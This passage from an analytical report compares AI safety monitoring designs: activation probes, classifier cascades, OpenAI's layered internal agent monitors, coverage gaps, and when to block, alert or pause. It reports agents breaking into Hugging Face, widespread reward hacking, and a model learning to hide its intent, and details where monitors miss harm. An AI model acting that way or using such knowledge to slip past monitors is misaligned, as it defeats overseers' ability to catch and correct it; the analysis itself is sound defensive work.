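| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

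The production system's clearest improvement is its lower compute use. It uses about an eighth as much as the text cascade and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute for serving Claude Opus 4. The same monitoring would add a larger percentage for a model that takes less compute to serve.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from its 2025 paper. Compared with the rebuilt version of the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The probe mainly reduced the compute needed. It also had the best record against human attackers, but they found too few vulnerabilities to settle the ranking.

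The design still depends on the probe, because an exchange that stays below its threshold never reaches the classifier, even if the harm would be obvious to anyone reading the text. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its answers. This is more plausible for requests about a particular weapon than for hacking, where a false story can change what the request appears to be for.

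### OpenAI's layers for its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade that the company runs on its internal agents. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People then respond to what remains.

Anthropic's production system ends in an automatic refusal, so it needs only enough stages to make that decision well. OpenAI's ends in review by staff, whose time is far scarcer than compute, and that justifies several rounds of filtering. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four layers passes on 5% of the harmless sessions it receives and 95% of the harmful ones. Of a million harmless sessions, 50,000 would get past the probes, 2,500 past the reviewer, 125 past the agent and about 6 past the automated investigation. But only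 81% of the harmful sessions would reach a person, because each layer drops 5% of those it receives. Correlated errors would let more harmless sessions through.

Not every layer has to be precise. The AI auditors that Hall and Thompson tested would give human reviewers too many cases to handle if each flag went straight to a person. But GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking, according to OpenTools. In the middle of a cascade, such an auditor with a 5% false positive rate would filter out 95% of the harmless cases and pass on nearly all the reward hacking.

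A thorough investigation at the end can be slow and expensive because it handles so few cases. Hall and Thompson recount that, for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to raise the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

OpenAI also sends a random sample of unflagged work to the later layers to find out what the probes miss. Without such a sample, nobody can measure a cascade's recall in real use, because the later layers would examine only cases that the probes had flagged.

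Suppose the probes flag 90 harmful sessions, and the later layers find one more in a random 10% of the unflagged work. The best estimate is that the probes missed ten, for a recall of 90%. But finding one case is compatible with an average of anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 cases per sample, so the probes may have missed almost none or as many as 56, which would put recall as low as 62%. When harm is rare, only a very large sample gives a precise estimate. Sampling also misses harm that the later layers don't recognise. The sample may be more useful as a source of examples, because even one missed case shows the developer what to add to the probes' training data.

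OpenAI also tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on a three-week outside test that found gaps in the coverage of the version in place up to 21 July. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

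Closing gaps in coverage can matter more than improving a monitor. A monitor with 95% recall that runs on 80% of sessions catches 76% of harm, if harm is evenly spread across sessions. Perfect recall would add 4 percentage points, while running the existing monitor on every session would add 19. But harm may not be evenly spread. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing research work, which OpenAI's earlier monitoring had mostly left out.

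### What each kind of deployer can use

The best combination depends on the deployer, because deployers differ in what they can read and what they have to prevent.

| Deployer | Evidence available | Suitable combination | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat service that runs its own model | Text, reasoning trace, activations | Probe on everything, exchange classifier on suspicious cases, later review of accounts | Knows little about who the user is |
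| Operator of an agent with tools | Tool calls and results, sometimes the trace and activations | Permission rules for each call, a session monitor that can pause the work | Harm spread over several sessions |
| Developer with internal agents | Everything | Probes, trace and action monitors, investigators, people | Unmonitored work, and monitors that share the agent's blind spots |
| Customer who uses a model through an API | Requests, answers, the customer's own tool calls | Exchange classifier, permission rules, session monitor | No probe, and at best a summary of the trace |

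A public chat service mainly has to stop misuse, often within a single answer, so its monitors must work while the model writes. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and a related model, Terra, by adding activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer on a sensitive subject during generation. Reviewing accounts later, for example with self-assessments, can catch persistent abusers whose individual requests look tolerable.

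An agent with tools can do harm that doesn't show in its final answer, so its operator gets more from monitoring its actions than from filtering its answers. A fixed list of permitted hosts and files handles the clearest cases with almost no computation. A language model can then check the whole session for plans that no single tool call reveals. This takes more computation, so an operator who also runs the underlying model can use a probe on its activations to choose when to run the check.

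A developer's internal agents justify the most monitoring. They may have access to model weights, training code and the monitors themselves, and the main concern is misbehaviour by the agent, which might not write down its plan. The developer also has every kind of evidence and can order staff to stop a run without having to explain a refusal to a customer. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release.

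A company that sends text to another company's model through an API can build a cascade only from text monitors. Based on the published figures, that means a cost of about 0.43 rather than 0.055. The two monitors will also tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing classifiers from different developers may reduce this overlap. Pairing a language model with fixed rules about tool calls, such as a list of permitted hosts, probably reduces it more, because persuasive text has no effect on fixed rules.

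The customer has poor access to the model's internals, but it knows more than the developer running the model about what the agent is allowed to do. A bank that deploys an agent knows which accounts the agent may touch and which employee asked for the transfer. The developer can detect suspicious activations but can't tell whether the bank approved the work. The customer's own software also executes the tool calls, so it can hold one back without the developer's help. Monitoring by both companies is therefore more useful than the customer's poor access would suggest, because each has evidence the other lacks.

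A customer who needs probes can switch to an open model. Goodfire built its reward hacking probes for such models, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. The customer then has to run the model and train and maintain the probes, and the model may be less capable than the closed one.

### When to block and when to alert

Developers agree that some signals should stop the work and others should only inform somebody. They disagree about which signals should do which, and the same company may decide differently for different products. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, while its self-assessments are only used in later review. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checked sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. By July, OpenAI had a monitor that could pause a long-running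 session.

Those who favor blocking argue that an alert may arrive too late to stop harm that is quick and permanent. Those who prefer alerts reply that most flags are false alarms, that each block gives an attacker feedback, and that a developer learns more from watching a bad plan unfold than from stopping it at the first odd step.

Much of this dispute comes down to a comparison of costs. If *p* is the probability that a flag is right, blocking is worthwhile when

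*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

where *H* is the harm that a block prevents and a later alert would not, and *C* is the cost of stopping harmless work. With a precision of 8%, a block has to prevent harm at least 11.5 times as large as the cost of a wrong interruption. That is easily true of nerve agents. It is false of an agent that leaves a weakness in code which nobody will run until next week, because an alert tomorrow would prevent the same harm and *H* is close to zero.

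An operator can therefore raise an alert when either monitor fires and block only when both do. With the two monitors from the start of the section and an error correlation of 0.1, alerts would cover 97% of harmful exchanges and blocks would cover 73%. About 42% of blocked exchanges would be harmful, so blocking would be worthwhile if the harm prevented by a correct block was at least 1.4 times the harm done by a wrong one. This policy never blocks harm that only one monitor can detect, so the operator needs separate rules for the worst of those cases.

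The formula doesn't settle everything, because people disagree about *H* and *C*. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks prevented harm. The company acknowledges that the safeguards get in the way of harmless users, and it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This lowers *C* while keeping the block in place, so it does little for a security professional who needs the stronger model.

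Blocking is also a poor response to very common misbehaviour. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks, and suggests that its probes could pause runs to stop a hack in progress. When hacking is this common, precision is easy to achieve, but an operator who paused every flagged run would stop at least half of the work. Goodfire also suggests using the flags to find broken environments and impossible tasks that invite cheating, so that developers can fix them before training continues. This looks more useful. Pausing runs during training carries a further risk, because if the model loses its reward when paused, training may favour cheating that the probe doesn't detect, much as penalties on reasoning traces once taught a model to hide its intent.

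Pausing falls between blocking and alerting, and OpenAI uses it for its long-running agents. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Several weeks after restoring access, the company had observed no serious circumvention.

Pausing an agent until the user approves its action can catch misbehaviour, because the user knows what the agent was supposed to do, but it can't stop misuse, because the user approving the action is the one who wants the harm. Even an honest user who sees ten false alarms a day may start approving actions without reading them, so a pause needs a lower false positive rate than a silent flag does.

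A pause has an advantage over an alert when people hesitate, because the agent stays stopped until somebody takes responsibility for restarting it. After an ordinary alert, the agent keeps working while the recipients decide whether to believe it. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test go on after the first alarm in June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
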